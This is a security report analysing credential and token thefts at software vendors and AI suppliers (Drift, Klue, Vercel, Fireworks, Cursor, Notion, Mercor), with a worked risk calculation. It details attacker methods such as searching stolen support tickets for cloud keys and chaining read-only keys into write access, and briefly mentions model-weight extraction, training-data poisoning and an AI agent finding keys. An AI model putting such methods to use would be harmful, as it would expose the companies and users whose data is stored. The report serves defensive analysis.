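| Adds harmful examples to training data | ATLAS AML.T0020, Poison Training Data |

An attacker can copy a model's weights using only methods that would work against any company. A security team that watches for strange inputs to its model, but not for unusual use of its integrations, could miss the whole theft. RH-ISAC used several of the same ATT&CK codes in its account of the Klue breach, including T1078 for the disused credential and T1528 for the theft of customers' tokens.

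An attacker who copies a model from storage gets the actual weights, while reconstructing the model through an endpoint is much less certain to work. Each answer from a model carries some information about its weights, and researchers have recovered one component of OpenAI models through ordinary paid access. But the experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how practical such attacks are.

### A worked example

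Suppose a firm has 40 integrations, each with a 1% chance per year that its vendor loses the token. Assume for now that these losses are independent.

Each integration then has a 99% chance of getting through the year without a loss. The chance that all 40 do is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance of at least one loss.

The firm draws its diagram and finds that six of the 40 integrations have a path to its training storage. Two are in use, a labelling service and an evaluation tool. Nobody uses the other four:

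- a note-taking tool that can read the research team's shared drive
- a support tool that can read a ticket containing a storage key
- a code scanner with access to the repository that controls the build system
- a former labelling vendor that still has a key to the training bucket.

| Integrations counted | Calculation | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 1 − 0.99^40 | 33% |
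| The six with a path to training storage | 1 − 0.99^6 | 5.9% |
| The two that remain after the firm removes the unused four | 1 − 0.99^2 | 2.0% |

Removing the four integrations cuts the firm's chance of losing a token that leads to its training data by about two-thirds. Its chance of losing any token falls only from 33% to 30%. Removing four integrations at random would have lowered the chance of losing a token with a path to training storage only to about 5.3% on average, and removing all 34 integrations without a path would not have lowered it. The firm could also break a path without disconnecting anything, for example by cancelling the storage key in the ticket.

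The 1% figure is a placeholder, and a real firm would have trouble finding a reliable number to replace it. The comparison depends less on this figure than the totals do. If the true rate were 5%, the same clean-up would still cut the chance from about 26% to 10%.

These percentages also give the chance of losing a token, which is higher than the chance of data theft because a thief still has to notice the path and follow it before someone revokes the token. If thieves managed that in one case out of ten, the firm's original 5.9% chance of a loss would mean about a 0.6% chance of theft. A patient competitor or an AI agent would be more likely to find the key in the ticket than an extortion group in a hurry, which might well miss it.

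### When one break-in exposes many tokens

The calculation treats each token as a separate risk, but one vendor may supply several integrations, and several vendors may store their tokens with the same hosting provider.

If a single vendor holds all six tokens with a path to training storage, and an intruder who gets in takes all of them, the yearly chance of a loss is 1% instead of 5.9%. Removing the four unused integrations may then limit what the intruder can reach, but the chance of a loss stays at 1% because the same break-in still exposes the other two tokens.

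A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose six vendors each have their own 1% risk, and all use one hosting provider with a separate 1% chance of exposing every token it stores. The chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99^7, or 6.8%. After the firm removes the four unused integrations, it is 1 − 0.99^3, or 3.0%. The hosting provider's share of the risk remains until the firm removes the last integration that depends on it. The firm may not know about this shared risk, because its records list six different vendors.

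Shared storage also changes how bad a loss can be. If one vendor held all 40 of the firm's tokens, the chance of any loss in a given year would fall from 33% to 1%, but a single break-in would expose all 40. The average number of tokens lost per year would stay at 0.4. Counting only how often losses happened would make the arrangement look much safer, although the firm might have to replace every credential at once while an intruder was already using them.

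The attacker also benefits from this concentration across companies. If a vendor has 200 customers and one in 20 has an integration with a path to training storage, an intruder who steals all the tokens gets access to about ten of these companies without knowing beforehand which ones they are.

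## What happened when software vendors lost their customers' tokens?

Between August 2025 and June 2026, intruders stole customers' tokens from at least four software vendors: Salesloft, Gainsight, Context.ai and Klue. Three of the thefts gave them access to Salesforce, the database where many companies keep their sales contacts, contracts and support requests. The Context.ai theft gave them access, through one employee's Google account, to secrets that customers had stored with the hosting company Vercel. Most of these incidents involved access that either the vendor or the customer had inherited, and which of them had inherited it affects who could have removed it.

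### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers, and it sends the information it collects to Salesforce. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, bought Drift in early 2024. It also acquired the tokens of Drift customers who had originally approved a different company.

Salesloft later published findings from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm. An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then moved into Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens. The findings did not cover how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

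Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves then copied large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, from 8 August 2025, or possibly earlier, until at least 18 August. In one sequence of queries, they counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They also requested the names, job titles and contact details of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently, and up to 10,000 support cases. They deleted their query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived, so victims could still look for evidence of the theft.

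Larsen and colleagues judged that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. After copying the records, the thieves searched them for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data warehouse company.

Support cases are a good place to look for keys because people paste them in when asking for help, and the tickets can stay in Salesforce for years. The identifier of a long-term Amazon key begins with AKIA, so a text search can find it among a million tickets. The identifier is useless without the secret half of the key, but people who paste one may well paste both. Larsen and colleagues advised victims to run much the same search on their own records, looking for AKIA, Snowflake's web address and words such as "password".

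Such keys can open storage buckets and data warehouses that Drift had no permission to access. Larsen and colleagues report that the thieves searched for such keys, but not that they used one to access either.

A business could lose a storage key through Drift without ever having used Drift, because the keys in a support ticket often belong to the customer who wrote it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported finding 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the support data that the thieves copied. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them. It also told customers to treat anything they had shared through its support system, including passwords, as compromised.

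On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens. Salesloft indicated at the time that the theft did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens nearly three weeks after the thieves had used them. The tokens gave access only to accounts connected to Drift, not to the rest of each company's mail. Larsen and colleagues then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

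Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, some of which may have lost little or nothing. Larsen and colleagues say that Google, Salesforce and Salesloft notified the organisations, but they do not say who first noticed the theft.

Drift was probably a current integration for many of these customers, since its chat window was still running on their websites. Salesloft had inherited Drift through an acquisition, but Larsen and colleagues do not link the theft to that acquisition, and Drift might have lost the tokens the same way if it had stayed independent.

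### Gainsight, November 2025

Gainsight's software helps companies keep their customers and reads much of its information from Salesforce. In November 2025 Salesforce detected unusual activity through Gainsight's applications, revoked their access and refresh tokens, and temporarily removed the applications from its marketplace. Google's analysts said they knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce instances. An instance is a separate installation of Salesforce, and a large company may have several, so the number of affected organisations could be lower.

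Gainsight was a Drift customer, and the thieves stole some of its data in August. People claiming responsibility for the November theft told journalists that they had used secrets from the Drift theft to get into Gainsight. If that is true, they went from one vendor's tokens to a second vendor's secrets and then to that vendor's customers, as in the cases in the previous section. But extortionists have reasons to exaggerate, so their account alone is weak evidence.

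The Drift and Gainsight thefts looked alike in the customers' logs. Obsidian Security's *Technical Analysis of the Klue Attack* (2026), which compares all three Salesforce campaigns, reports that in both cases the thieves' first probes were uniform in timing and source address across the affected customers. In the Drift case, the probes that Obsidian saw all came from one address within two hours. This suggests that an automated process was working through a list of tokens, which would let a thief try hundreds of companies before any of them could warn the others.

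Push Security (2026), which sells browser security software, says the Drift and Gainsight thefts together affected over 1,000 organisations and exposed more than 1.5 billion records, but gives no source for either figure. Google's two counts add up to a little over 900 organisations, even if none appears in both and each Salesforce instance belonged to a different one.

As far as public accounts show, customers were still using Gainsight's integrations. If the attackers' story is true, the outdated part was a secret that should have stopped working after the August theft.

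### Klue, June 2026

According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), which presents the findings of a security firm that Klue hired, the intruder used a GitHub personal access token on 11 June 2026 to add code to the service that connected Klue with its customers' systems. Such a token is a string that lets software act on GitHub as a particular account. The new code collected the customers' access and refresh tokens. The service needed those tokens to work, so code running inside it was well placed to read them.

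The token was probably the credential left over from the abandoned prototype that Huntress described. Klue's summary does not mention the prototype or the 2022 pilot, but NHIMG (2026), a group that specialises in credentials used by software, treats the GitHub token and the pilot credential as the same credential. In a June statement quoted by BetaKit, Klue blamed a "legacy credential associated with an integration service", which fits this account. FINRA's description of a service-account credential can also fit, because a service account can have a personal access token. According to NHIMG, a Klue spokesperson said the company had given the credential to a third party for the pilot.

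If another company received the token in 2022, copies may have remained on computers that Klue did not control. CrowdStrike could not establish how the intruder got the token. Klue calls it "previously compromised", so someone probably obtained it before the day of the attack. Obsidian Security suggests several possibilities, including an infected device and a developer accidentally publishing the token in code. The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it* reports that Klue had not identified who held the credential or why it stayed active for four years.

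#### About a day of copying

Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) puts the earliest activity at 12:56 UTC on 11 June. Obsidian describes what happened at four of the affected organisations, labelled below with arbitrary letters.

| Organisation | First probe | When the copying took place | What the thieves took |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start of the campaign | At once, continuing into the next day | About 13.9 million records, the highest count of the four |
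| B | About 3.5 hours later | After about 30 minutes, in a single session | Many kinds of record, including email messages and logins |
| C | About 3.5 hours later | After about 6.5 hours | Only ten kinds of record, but the most data by volume |
| D | About 11 hours later | At once, for about 12 hours overnight | More than 100 kinds of record, including support cases and file attachments |

The variation suggests that somebody was making decisions during the theft, or at least running the scripts separately for different victims. The basic method was always to ask Salesforce for a list of every kind of record the token could open, then request the records in batches.

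Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, according to Datadog, so copying 13.9 million would take at least 6,950 requests. In *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft*, McCabe and Feminella (2026), of the security firm ReliaQuest, report almost a thousand queries in 15 minutes in at least one customer's account. At that pace, a thief's script could make 6,950 requests in less than two hours.

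The extortionists behind the Klue theft do not seem to have been selective. Datadog found failed requests for tables that were too large to return or that the integration had no permission to read. Huntress found that many of the files the extortionists later published contained only system logs and routine application data, because they had exported everything they could. The Drift thieves searched support records for keys, but the victims and investigators of the Klue theft do not report a similar search. The Klue extortionists might still have searched the stolen data on their own computers, where no victim could see it.

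McCabe and Feminella were also looking into a report that the intruder had queried one organisation's security-monitoring tools. They had not verified it, and they thought the intruder might simply have been trying everything within reach.

#### Who noticed, and when the customers found out

Klue says that Salesforce warned it on 12 June about suspicious activity coming from its integration service. It says it shut down the affected parts of the service, disabled the GitHub tokens and replaced its OAuth credentials that same morning. Huntress, however, wrote that Klue had noticed unusual network connections. Risky Bulletin, a security newsletter, credits the discovery to alerts at Huntress and ReliaQuest, and says the two firms later notified Klue. Klue's version is probably the most reliable on this point, because Klue received the warning, published its account after a full investigation,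 and credits Salesforce rather than itself.

CrowdStrike found no sign of the intruder in Klue's systems after 12 June. This does not show when the thieves stopped using the stolen tokens, because they were querying Salesforce from their own servers. Datadog dates the revocation of all customers' OAuth credentials to 13 June, a day later than Klue's summary suggests. But Datadog tells its customers to focus their searches on 11 and 12 June, which is consistent with about a day of theft.

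Klue sent its customers a general warning on 13 June but did not say which of them had lost data to the thieves. Extortion emails reached Huntress employees on 16 June. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, confirmed on 17 June that the thieves had reached part of its Salesforce data. On the same day, five days after the warning to Klue, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisory* (2026) that it had cut off Klue's application for all customers.

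#### How many companies, and what they lost

Klue has not published a count of victims. The often-repeated figure of 195 comes from a second group of extortionists, who claimed to have taken the data from Icarus, the group behind the original theft. The Next Web attributes the claim to a TechCrunch report. SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked* counts roughly two dozen companies that confirmed the theft. The true total may be higher, since Klue has hundreds of customers and not every victim makes an announcement. But according to SecurityWeek, some customers, such as Autodesk, might not have connected Klue to Salesforce. NHIMG found no reputable source for claims of 700 or more Klue victims. That number may have come from the Drift case.

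The companies that have described their losses mostly report losing data from a sales database. Huntress's losses included sales staff's notes on possible deals. Recorded Future reported losing client contacts and possibly some contract information, but found no evidence that anyone had reached its internal databases or proprietary systems. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding software flaws, confirmed in its *Security Advisory* that the exposure was limited to Salesforce.

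According to FINRA, the thieves also stole tokens for Google Drive, SharePoint and Slack. Those services are more likely than Salesforce to hold machine-learning material. Klue also connected to Gong, which records and transcribes sales calls. A large collection of transcripts could serve as training data for a sales assistant. Gong says in *Klue Security Incident* (2026) that it has not identified any direct impact on customers' recordings or transcripts. Huntress found that the thieves had accessed only information about its own employees in Gong, and LastPass found no evidence of access to its Gong data.

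Klue's chief executive said there was no evidence that the theft had affected customer content stored in Klue's platform, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). This fits CrowdStrike's finding that the intruder stayed within systems related to the integration service. The data on the vendor's platform could therefore be intact even though the thieves took data from its customers' databases.

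On 22 June Icarus published stolen files from Huntress and several other companies. A few days later Klue told its customers that Icarus said it was deleting the data, and that a second group had obtained some of it through a mistake by the Icarus operator. Icarus believed the second group had only samples from some customers, and asked Klue to tell customers not to pay that group. The second group alleged that Klue had paid Icarus. TechCrunch could not verify this, and Klue did not respond to its question. Nobody outside the two groups can confirm that all the copies are gone.

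### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

Two months before the Klue theft, an intruder got into Vercel through an AI product that its maker had discontinued. Vercel hosts websites and web applications for developers. Vercel (2026), in its security bulletin, gives this sequence:

1. The intruder compromised Context.ai, which made an AI tool that a Vercel employee used.
2. With that access, the intruder took over the employee's Google Workspace account at Vercel.
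3. The Google account gave the intruder access to the employee's Vercel account, and from there to one of Vercel's internal environments.
4. The intruder moved through Vercel's systems, then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables.

Developers use environment variables, which are settings that a program reads while running, to supply API keys and database passwords without writing them into the code. On Vercel, a customer could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading its value back. The intruder got variables without that mark. Vercel calls such variables "non-sensitive" whatever they contain, and it told customers to treat any API keys, database credentials and signing keys among them as potentially exposed.

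Vercel first identified what it called a limited subset of customers, then a small number of more accounts, but it gives no total. Its review also found a few customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to the incident. With GitHub, Microsoft and others, it confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes, which many other developers install. The bulletin's updates begin on 19 April, and Vercel closed the incident on 16 October. Vercel does not say when the intruder first got in or who noticed.

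According to Push Security, Context.ai said Vercel was not a registered customer. Push Security identifies the application as part of an "AI Office Suite", a consumer product that Context.ai had since replaced with one for businesses. The application's permission to access the employee's account was still active. Vercel says this Google application was part of a broader compromise that may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations.

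Push Security infers that the Vercel employee tried the product and forgot about it. This is plausible, but Vercel says only that the employee used the tool. The grant was inherited in either case, because Context.ai had retired the product it was for. Push also repeats a theory from the security firm Hudson Rock, which it calls believable but unverified, that the attack began when a Context.ai employee picked up password-stealing software while looking for cheats for the game Roblox. On a criminal forum, someone using the name of the well-known group ShinyHunters offered what they said were Vercel's access keys, source code and database data. Push reports a ransom demand of $2 million. Vercel's bulletin confirms that the environment variables were stolen, but does not confirm the theft of source code or database data.

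It is also unclear how the intruder got from Context.ai to control of the employee's Google account. An OAuth token does not normally let anyone log in as the user. Push says the intruder used tokens stored by Context.ai, while Vercel says only that the intruder used access gained there. If the grant covered mail, the intruder could perhaps have read login codes or password-reset messages, but neither company says so. Without knowing how the intruder took over the account, it is hard to tell whether a narrower scope would have stopped the attack.

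This incident came closer to machine-learning systems than the Salesforce thefts did, because an application that calls a language model usually needs a key to the model provider, and developers ordinarily keep that key in an environment variable. A database password stored there could give an intruder access to saved prompts. Vercel does not report that the intruder used any of the stolen values in these ways.

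Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project or account would not be enough to protect them, because that does not cancel the keys stored in it. A developer who deleted an old project without cancelling its keys would have left a thief with working access and lost a record of which keys to replace.

Similar grants are probably common. In its own monitoring, Push finds an average of 17 different AI applications connected to each organisation's Microsoft and Google accounts, though this average does not show how many are still in use.

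### How the four thefts compare

| | Salesloft Drift | Gainsight | Klue | Context.ai and Vercel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Salesloft's GitHub account | Unconfirmed; attackers say they used secrets from the Drift theft | An old GitHub token | A compromise of Context.ai, cause unconfirmed |
| What was inherited | A product and its customers' tokens, through an acquisition | Possibly a secret that should have stopped working | A credential for an abandoned prototype | A grant to a discontinued product |
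| What the stolen access opened | Salesforce records and a few mailboxes | Salesforce records | Salesforce records and some Gong data | An employee's accounts, then customers' environment variables |
| Known dates | 8 to 18 August 2025, possibly longer | November 2025 | 11 and 12 June 2026 | April 2026, start not published |
| Who noticed | Not published | Salesforce | Salesforce, by Klue's account | Not published |
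| Reported scale | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | Over 200 Salesforce instances potentially affected | About two dozen companies confirmed, 195 claimed by extortionists | A "limited subset" of customers, plus a few more |

These counts cannot be used to rank the incidents by size. Google's figures for Drift and Gainsight include organisations that were only potentially affected, while SecurityWeek's count of two dozen for Klue includes only those that came forward. The Klue figure most comparable to Google's is 195, but it came from criminals who were trying to collect money.

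Vercel is the only victim in the four cases that could clearly have prevented its losses by removing one of its own inherited grants. Klue's and Drift's customers had no control over what their vendors had inherited. A customer that had stopped using one of these products could have protected itself by disconnecting it, but the public accounts do not show how many victims had stopped. These cases are therefore stronger evidence that vendors should retire old credentials than that customers can protect themselves by deleting old grants.

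Salesforce was well placed to notice the thefts because it could see how an application behaved across many customers at once. Klue's application had behaved very regularly before the attack, according to Obsidian, and the thieves' requests differed in several ways. An individual customer could also have noticed the change if it had been monitoring the application. But Klue credited Salesforce after its own investigation, and for some victims the extortion emails may have been the first clear sign of the theft.

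The confirmed losses were mainly customer records and secrets. None of the companies that described their losses reported stolen model weights or training datasets. SecurityWeek's list of Klue victims includes Cresta, which makes AI software for call centres, but the article describes the stolen information as mainly business contact and support data.

That absence is fairly good evidence about what the thieves took directly from Salesforce, where companies rarely keep weights, but weaker evidence about what happened afterwards. If a thief found a storage key in a stolen ticket and used it months later, that use would appear in the storage service's logs. The key's owner might not be the company that lost the ticket, and might never connect the two events.

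Customer records and training data can also overlap. A company that fine-tunes a support assistant may train it on the same tickets it keeps in Salesforce. Thieves who copied those tickets would have copied most of the training data, even though the company would report the loss as support cases.

Other integrations connect directly to data warehouses, so a thief may not need to find a key in a ticket first. Push Security describes a more recent breach at Anodot, which makes software that looks for anomalies in business data. The breach affected Snowflake customers, and Push names the games company Rockstar as a prominent victim. Push does not say whether any of the affected data was for training models.

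## What was taken when AI suppliers lost their credentials?

Klue and Salesloft held tokens that gave access mainly to sales records. A company that trains or runs models for other businesses routinely stores datasets, weights and prompts, so an intruder may be able to take them without first finding a key in a support ticket. In October 2026 intruders breached one such company, Fireworks AI, which runs and fine-tunes open models (models whose weights anyone can download). Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Three of them have traced losses of their own to Fireworks: Uber, the coding-tool company Cursor, and Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents.

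### Two ways into Fireworks

On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which compares the companies' public statements, reports that the intruder used these credentials to read environment variables in customers' evaluation jobs. An evaluation job gives a model test questions and scores its answers. It often needs its own credentials, such as a key to a second model that does the scoring or to the storage that holds the questions. Customers had saved API keys and tokens in these jobs, much as Vercel's customers had saved theirs in application settings.

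The intruder's other way in was through a supplier's supplier, a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The cloud company had a security incident on 23 October. The next day the intruder used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an "unauthorized workload" there, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks' customers had probably never approved the cloud company or dealt with it. Fireworks detected this intrusion the day it happened and has seen no successful entry into its customer-facing systems since 25 October, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews.

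Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the company's internal credentials. It blames a group that makes money from LLMjacking. Such a group would mainly want keys, but this one also obtained a good deal of data.

### What Fireworks reported in October and in November

Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October, three days after it found the misuse. By 9 November, it had hired investigators from Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and it published an update that day describing a much larger loss.

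| | Bulletin of 9 October | Update of 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' secrets | Exposed in a limited number of accounts | Exposed in a limited number of accounts |
| Account and billing records | No sign of exposure | Exposed, including invoices, balances and usage |
| Customers' datasets | No evidence of access | Exposed in a limited number of accounts |
| Model weights | No evidence of access | Incomplete weights exposed in a limited number of accounts |
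| Live requests to models | No evidence of access | No impact found |

The October bulletin may have been accurate when Fireworks published it, because the intruder did not reach the development machines until two weeks later. 杨 attributes the larger loss to that later intrusion. But Unit 42's investigation could have found earlier thefts that Fireworks had missed. Either way, a customer that took "no evidence of access" to mean its data was safe would have left its datasets on the platform for the 15 days before the intruder returned.

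"Incomplete" weights could be models partway through training or partial copies of finished ones. 杨 uses a Chinese word for "unfinished", which suggests models still in training. Customers who fine-tune an open model start from public weights, so the value lies in what their own data added, and an unfinished version may already contain much of that. The Salesforce and Vercel thefts produced no reports of this kind of loss, so Fireworks' update is considerably stronger evidence that an intruder at a supplier can reach both weights and training datasets. Uber, Cursor and Notion have described other kinds of loss, so the weights probably belonged to other customers.

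Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that Fireworks found no impact to three of its products, Inference, Training SDK and Nexus. By default, these products do not keep customers' data after processing it, which leaves little for a thief to copy. The intruder seems to have found data in the parts of the platform that store files. Fireworks has since suspended the tools customers used to upload and download their datasets for training and for batch inference, in which a model processes a large stored file of requests.

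### Uber's driver records

On 7 October someone used Fireworks' credentials to read personal information about Uber drivers, including driver's licence details. Fireworks had discovered a day earlier that its credentials were being misused and had begun to contain the breach, but it had not yet disabled the ones that gave access to Uber's data, perhaps because it did not know the intruder had them. It told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection that day.

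Sources differ on where the data was. David places it in a cloud storage environment that Uber had built for the supplier. According to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026), Uber's notices to state authorities described access to Uber's account with the supplier. If David is right, Uber controlled the storage and could have limited who read the data, from where and how much. This would also explain how Fireworks could warn Uber and, on the same day, report no evidence of access to customers' datasets, since Uber's files would not have been on Fireworks' platform.

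Uber's alerts did not fire. The intruder used a valid credential to read storage that Fireworks was supposed to read, so alerts for failed logins or unfamiliar accounts would not have caught the intrusion. Uber would probably have needed a different alert, such as one based on the network address of the requests or the number of files one user read in an hour.

Uber's notices list at least 7,870 people in three states. Uber has not given a total, so the true number is probably higher. The company says it has found no misuse of the data. It is unclear from these reports whether Fireworks needed the licences to train a model or only to run one on them, but a supplier that only runs a model on sensitive documents can expose them as easily as one that trains on them.

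### Cursor's agent traces

Cursor used Fireworks to train and run models, and shared data with it through a storage bucket. In *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, Cursor said that an attacker had obtained the access key it issued to Fireworks, and that Fireworks had exposed the key. The key gave read-only access to the bucket.

The bucket contained agent traces, mostly from 2025, that Cursor had made available for training models. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps a user's data out of training. The attacker therefore had training data as soon as the key worked.

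Neither company has explained where Fireworks kept the key. It may have been among the secrets in the evaluation jobs, but nothing public confirms this.

#### Why the traces contained credentials

A coding agent opens configuration files, runs commands and reads the output, and it sometimes has to log in to a database or an outside service to test its work. A full trace records all of this, including any password in a file the agent opened, even if the user never typed the password and the agent never mentioned it in its answer.

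Companies can search traces for secrets and remove them before storing or sharing the data. This works best for keys in a recognisable format, such as Amazon's, and less well for passwords that engineers made up, which look like any other word. The parts of a trace most likely to contain secrets, such as file contents and command output, are also useful for training, because a model learning to act as an agent has to learn how to respond to them. Deleting all of it would be safer but would make the dataset much less useful.

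Cursor's traces still contained some credentials. Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that the theft exposed traces from fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode, and API credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01% of customers. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) applies the 0.05% to all users, which would mean more people. Because a single working credential can be enough to open another system, these small percentages are a poor measure of how far the attacker could go.

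#### How read-only access became write access

The attacker started with a key that could only read old files and ended by changing software that Cursor was distributing to its users. The public accounts give this order:

1. The attacker used the Fireworks key to copy the traces.
2. Credentials in a small number of traces opened some of the outside software services that Cursor used for its own business.
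3. In those services the attacker reached archived code repositories, some support data, email conversations, usage statistics and summaries of users' conversations with agents. Le Monde Informatique adds that the attacker also reached credentials that customers had sent to Cursor's support staff.
4. The data from Cursor's internal systems contained another credential, which could write to the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. A cache is a store of copies that a service keeps so that it can deliver them quickly.
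5. On 29 October the attacker used that credential to put altered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in the cache.
6. Users who requested those versions from the marketplace could receive the attacker's copies.

The Fireworks key had read-only access to one bucket throughout. But anyone who read the bucket could use the passwords in it, each of which had its own permissions, and a later credential in the chain allowed writing. Someone reviewing only the key's permissions could reasonably have rated it low-risk, because its wider reach depended on the secrets in the bucket.

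By putting the files directly in the cache, the attacker also avoided having to publish them through the usual channels. Open VSX, the public collection that supplies extensions to Cursor's marketplace, never held the altered versions. Cursor's own application was better protected. The attacker did not reach the separate system where the company kept its release code or get the keys that sign official updates, according to 송 (2026), in *커서, 클로드 코드 악성 확장의 출발점으로 파이어웍스 지목…노출된 키로 작업 기록 복사했다*.

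#### What the altered extension did

The altered extension was available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, according to Cursor's *Security notice* of the same day. It collected details of the user's computer, including the names of its environment variables, and sent them to the attacker. It also tried to give the attacker permanent remote access, but this failed on most machines because the code contained errors and the extension usually lacked the administrator rights needed to turn on remote login. The extension still left the attacker's login key on the machine, along with a program that tried to reconnect about every 60 seconds. Removing the extension did not remove the key or the program.

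Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users received the altered files. This is the number of users who requested the affected versions that day, not the number of infected machines. The notice of 29 October named only version 2.1.313 of the extension. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Cursor later added version 2.1.312. A user who had checked only for 2.1.313 could therefore have missed an infection.

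Radar Digital reports that Cursor blocked the attacker's last known activity on 1 November, three days after it took the extension down. Cursor says the attacker did not compromise its production systems, customers' code repositories or data protected by Privacy Mode.

### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion used Fireworks to run open models inside its product and to sort conversations for a feature called Insights, which shows customers how their employees use Notion's AI. Notion (2026), in its security advisory, gives these dates:

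| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of its data. Notion finds that the set includes synthetic test data and no customer data |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruders may have accessed customer data after all |
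| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which data the intrusion affected |
| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers |

The data confirmed stolen included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the separate areas that Notion gives its customers. For the vast majority of those workspaces, nothing attached to a transcript identified the person or workspace it came from. This gives some protection, but a thief can still read the names of employers, colleagues or clients that people often mention in conversation.

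Notion's transcripts also lacked the results of "tool calls", which are what an AI assistant gets back when it searches a document or runs a program. Such results are common in the sessions that Cursor's agent traces come from. Someone reading Notion's transcripts would find a password only if it appeared in the conversation, for example if a user had pasted it in. Notion told affected customers to replace any credentials they had entered that way.

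The transcripts complicate Fireworks' statement that its Inference product was unaffected, because a Notion customer might reasonably see these chats as text Notion sent to a model and expect Fireworks not to keep it. Fireworks nevertheless held a dataset of them. Sorting many conversations in one job generally requires a stored file of inputs, and a promise not to retain live requests may not cover that file.

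Notion also needed Fireworks' help to learn what it had lost. It analysed a dataset that Fireworks supplied on 8 November, four days after Notion had deleted its data there. A company that hands over its files depends on the supplier's records, whereas it could check its own access logs if it had instead given the supplier a key to its own storage.

### One intruder or several?

All three customers' losses came after Fireworks' discovery on 6 October, and each company attributes its loss to Fireworks. But David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

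The timing of the Uber access, on 7 October, fits the misuse of internal credentials that Fireworks had found the day before. Fireworks did not contact Notion until 2 November. That timing fits the 24 October intrusion better, but Notion does not say which incident exposed its data. Cursor's public account does not give the date its key was stolen.

Fireworks calls the 24 October intruder "the unauthorized third party", which suggests that it attributes both entries to the same people. Different people may have attacked Cursor. According to Greig, Google's investigators have found that some LLMjacking groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to others. Putting remote-access software on thousands of developers' computers also seems an indirect way to resell model access, though such computers often hold keys to models.

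If several groups have copies of the stolen secrets, stopping one group does not make the secrets safe. Other Fireworks customers therefore have to replace every credential they stored with the company, whoever took it.

### Mercor and the AI laboratories' data

Mercor, which prepares training data for AI laboratories, confirmed in 2026 that an attack had exposed data it was collecting for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026). The attack came through a tampered copy of LiteLLM, a software package that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface.

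This evidence is thin because it comes from a newsletter's brief summary of what Mercor confirmed. It supports the claim that the breach affected data intended for the three laboratories. The summary describes the data as "exposed", which does not establish whether anyone copied it, how much there was, or whether all three laboratories lost the same kind of material. It also does not report that the intruders entered any laboratory's own systems or took a model.

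Even so, the case shows a different risk from the theft of Cursor's key. A company preparing data for a laboratory may hold expert-written questions, model answers and grading instructions. These can reveal which skills the laboratory is trying to teach and how it judges success, and a competitor could use that information without seeing the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made a similar point about research methods.

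Three competing laboratories used the same supplier, Mercor, so one break-in could affect all of them, however well each protected its own network. Cancelling a token would not have helped much, because the intruders did not need a laboratory's token to read files Mercor already held. A laboratory can reduce this exposure by sending less material, or by having the supplier delete it when a job ends.

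### Current suppliers, old files and old keys

As far as the public accounts show, the Fireworks and Mercor breaches did not depend on inherited integrations, so they should not count as attacks through forgotten access. Uber, Cursor and Notion were all using Fireworks at the time. Mercor was still collecting data for its clients, and its attackers got in through a software package rather than through access that a client had given Mercor. The companies would probably have suffered the same losses even if they had disconnected every supplier they no longer used.

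These cases are still useful evidence of what forgotten access could do. A storage key opens the same files whether or not anyone still needs it. If Cursor had stopped using Fireworks at the start of 2026 but left the key and bucket in place, a thief who obtained the key in October could have followed the same route. Cursor might also have learned of the theft later than it did, because a supplier may have no working contact at a former customer, and an engineer who has moved to other projects is unlikely to read the supplier's security bulletins.

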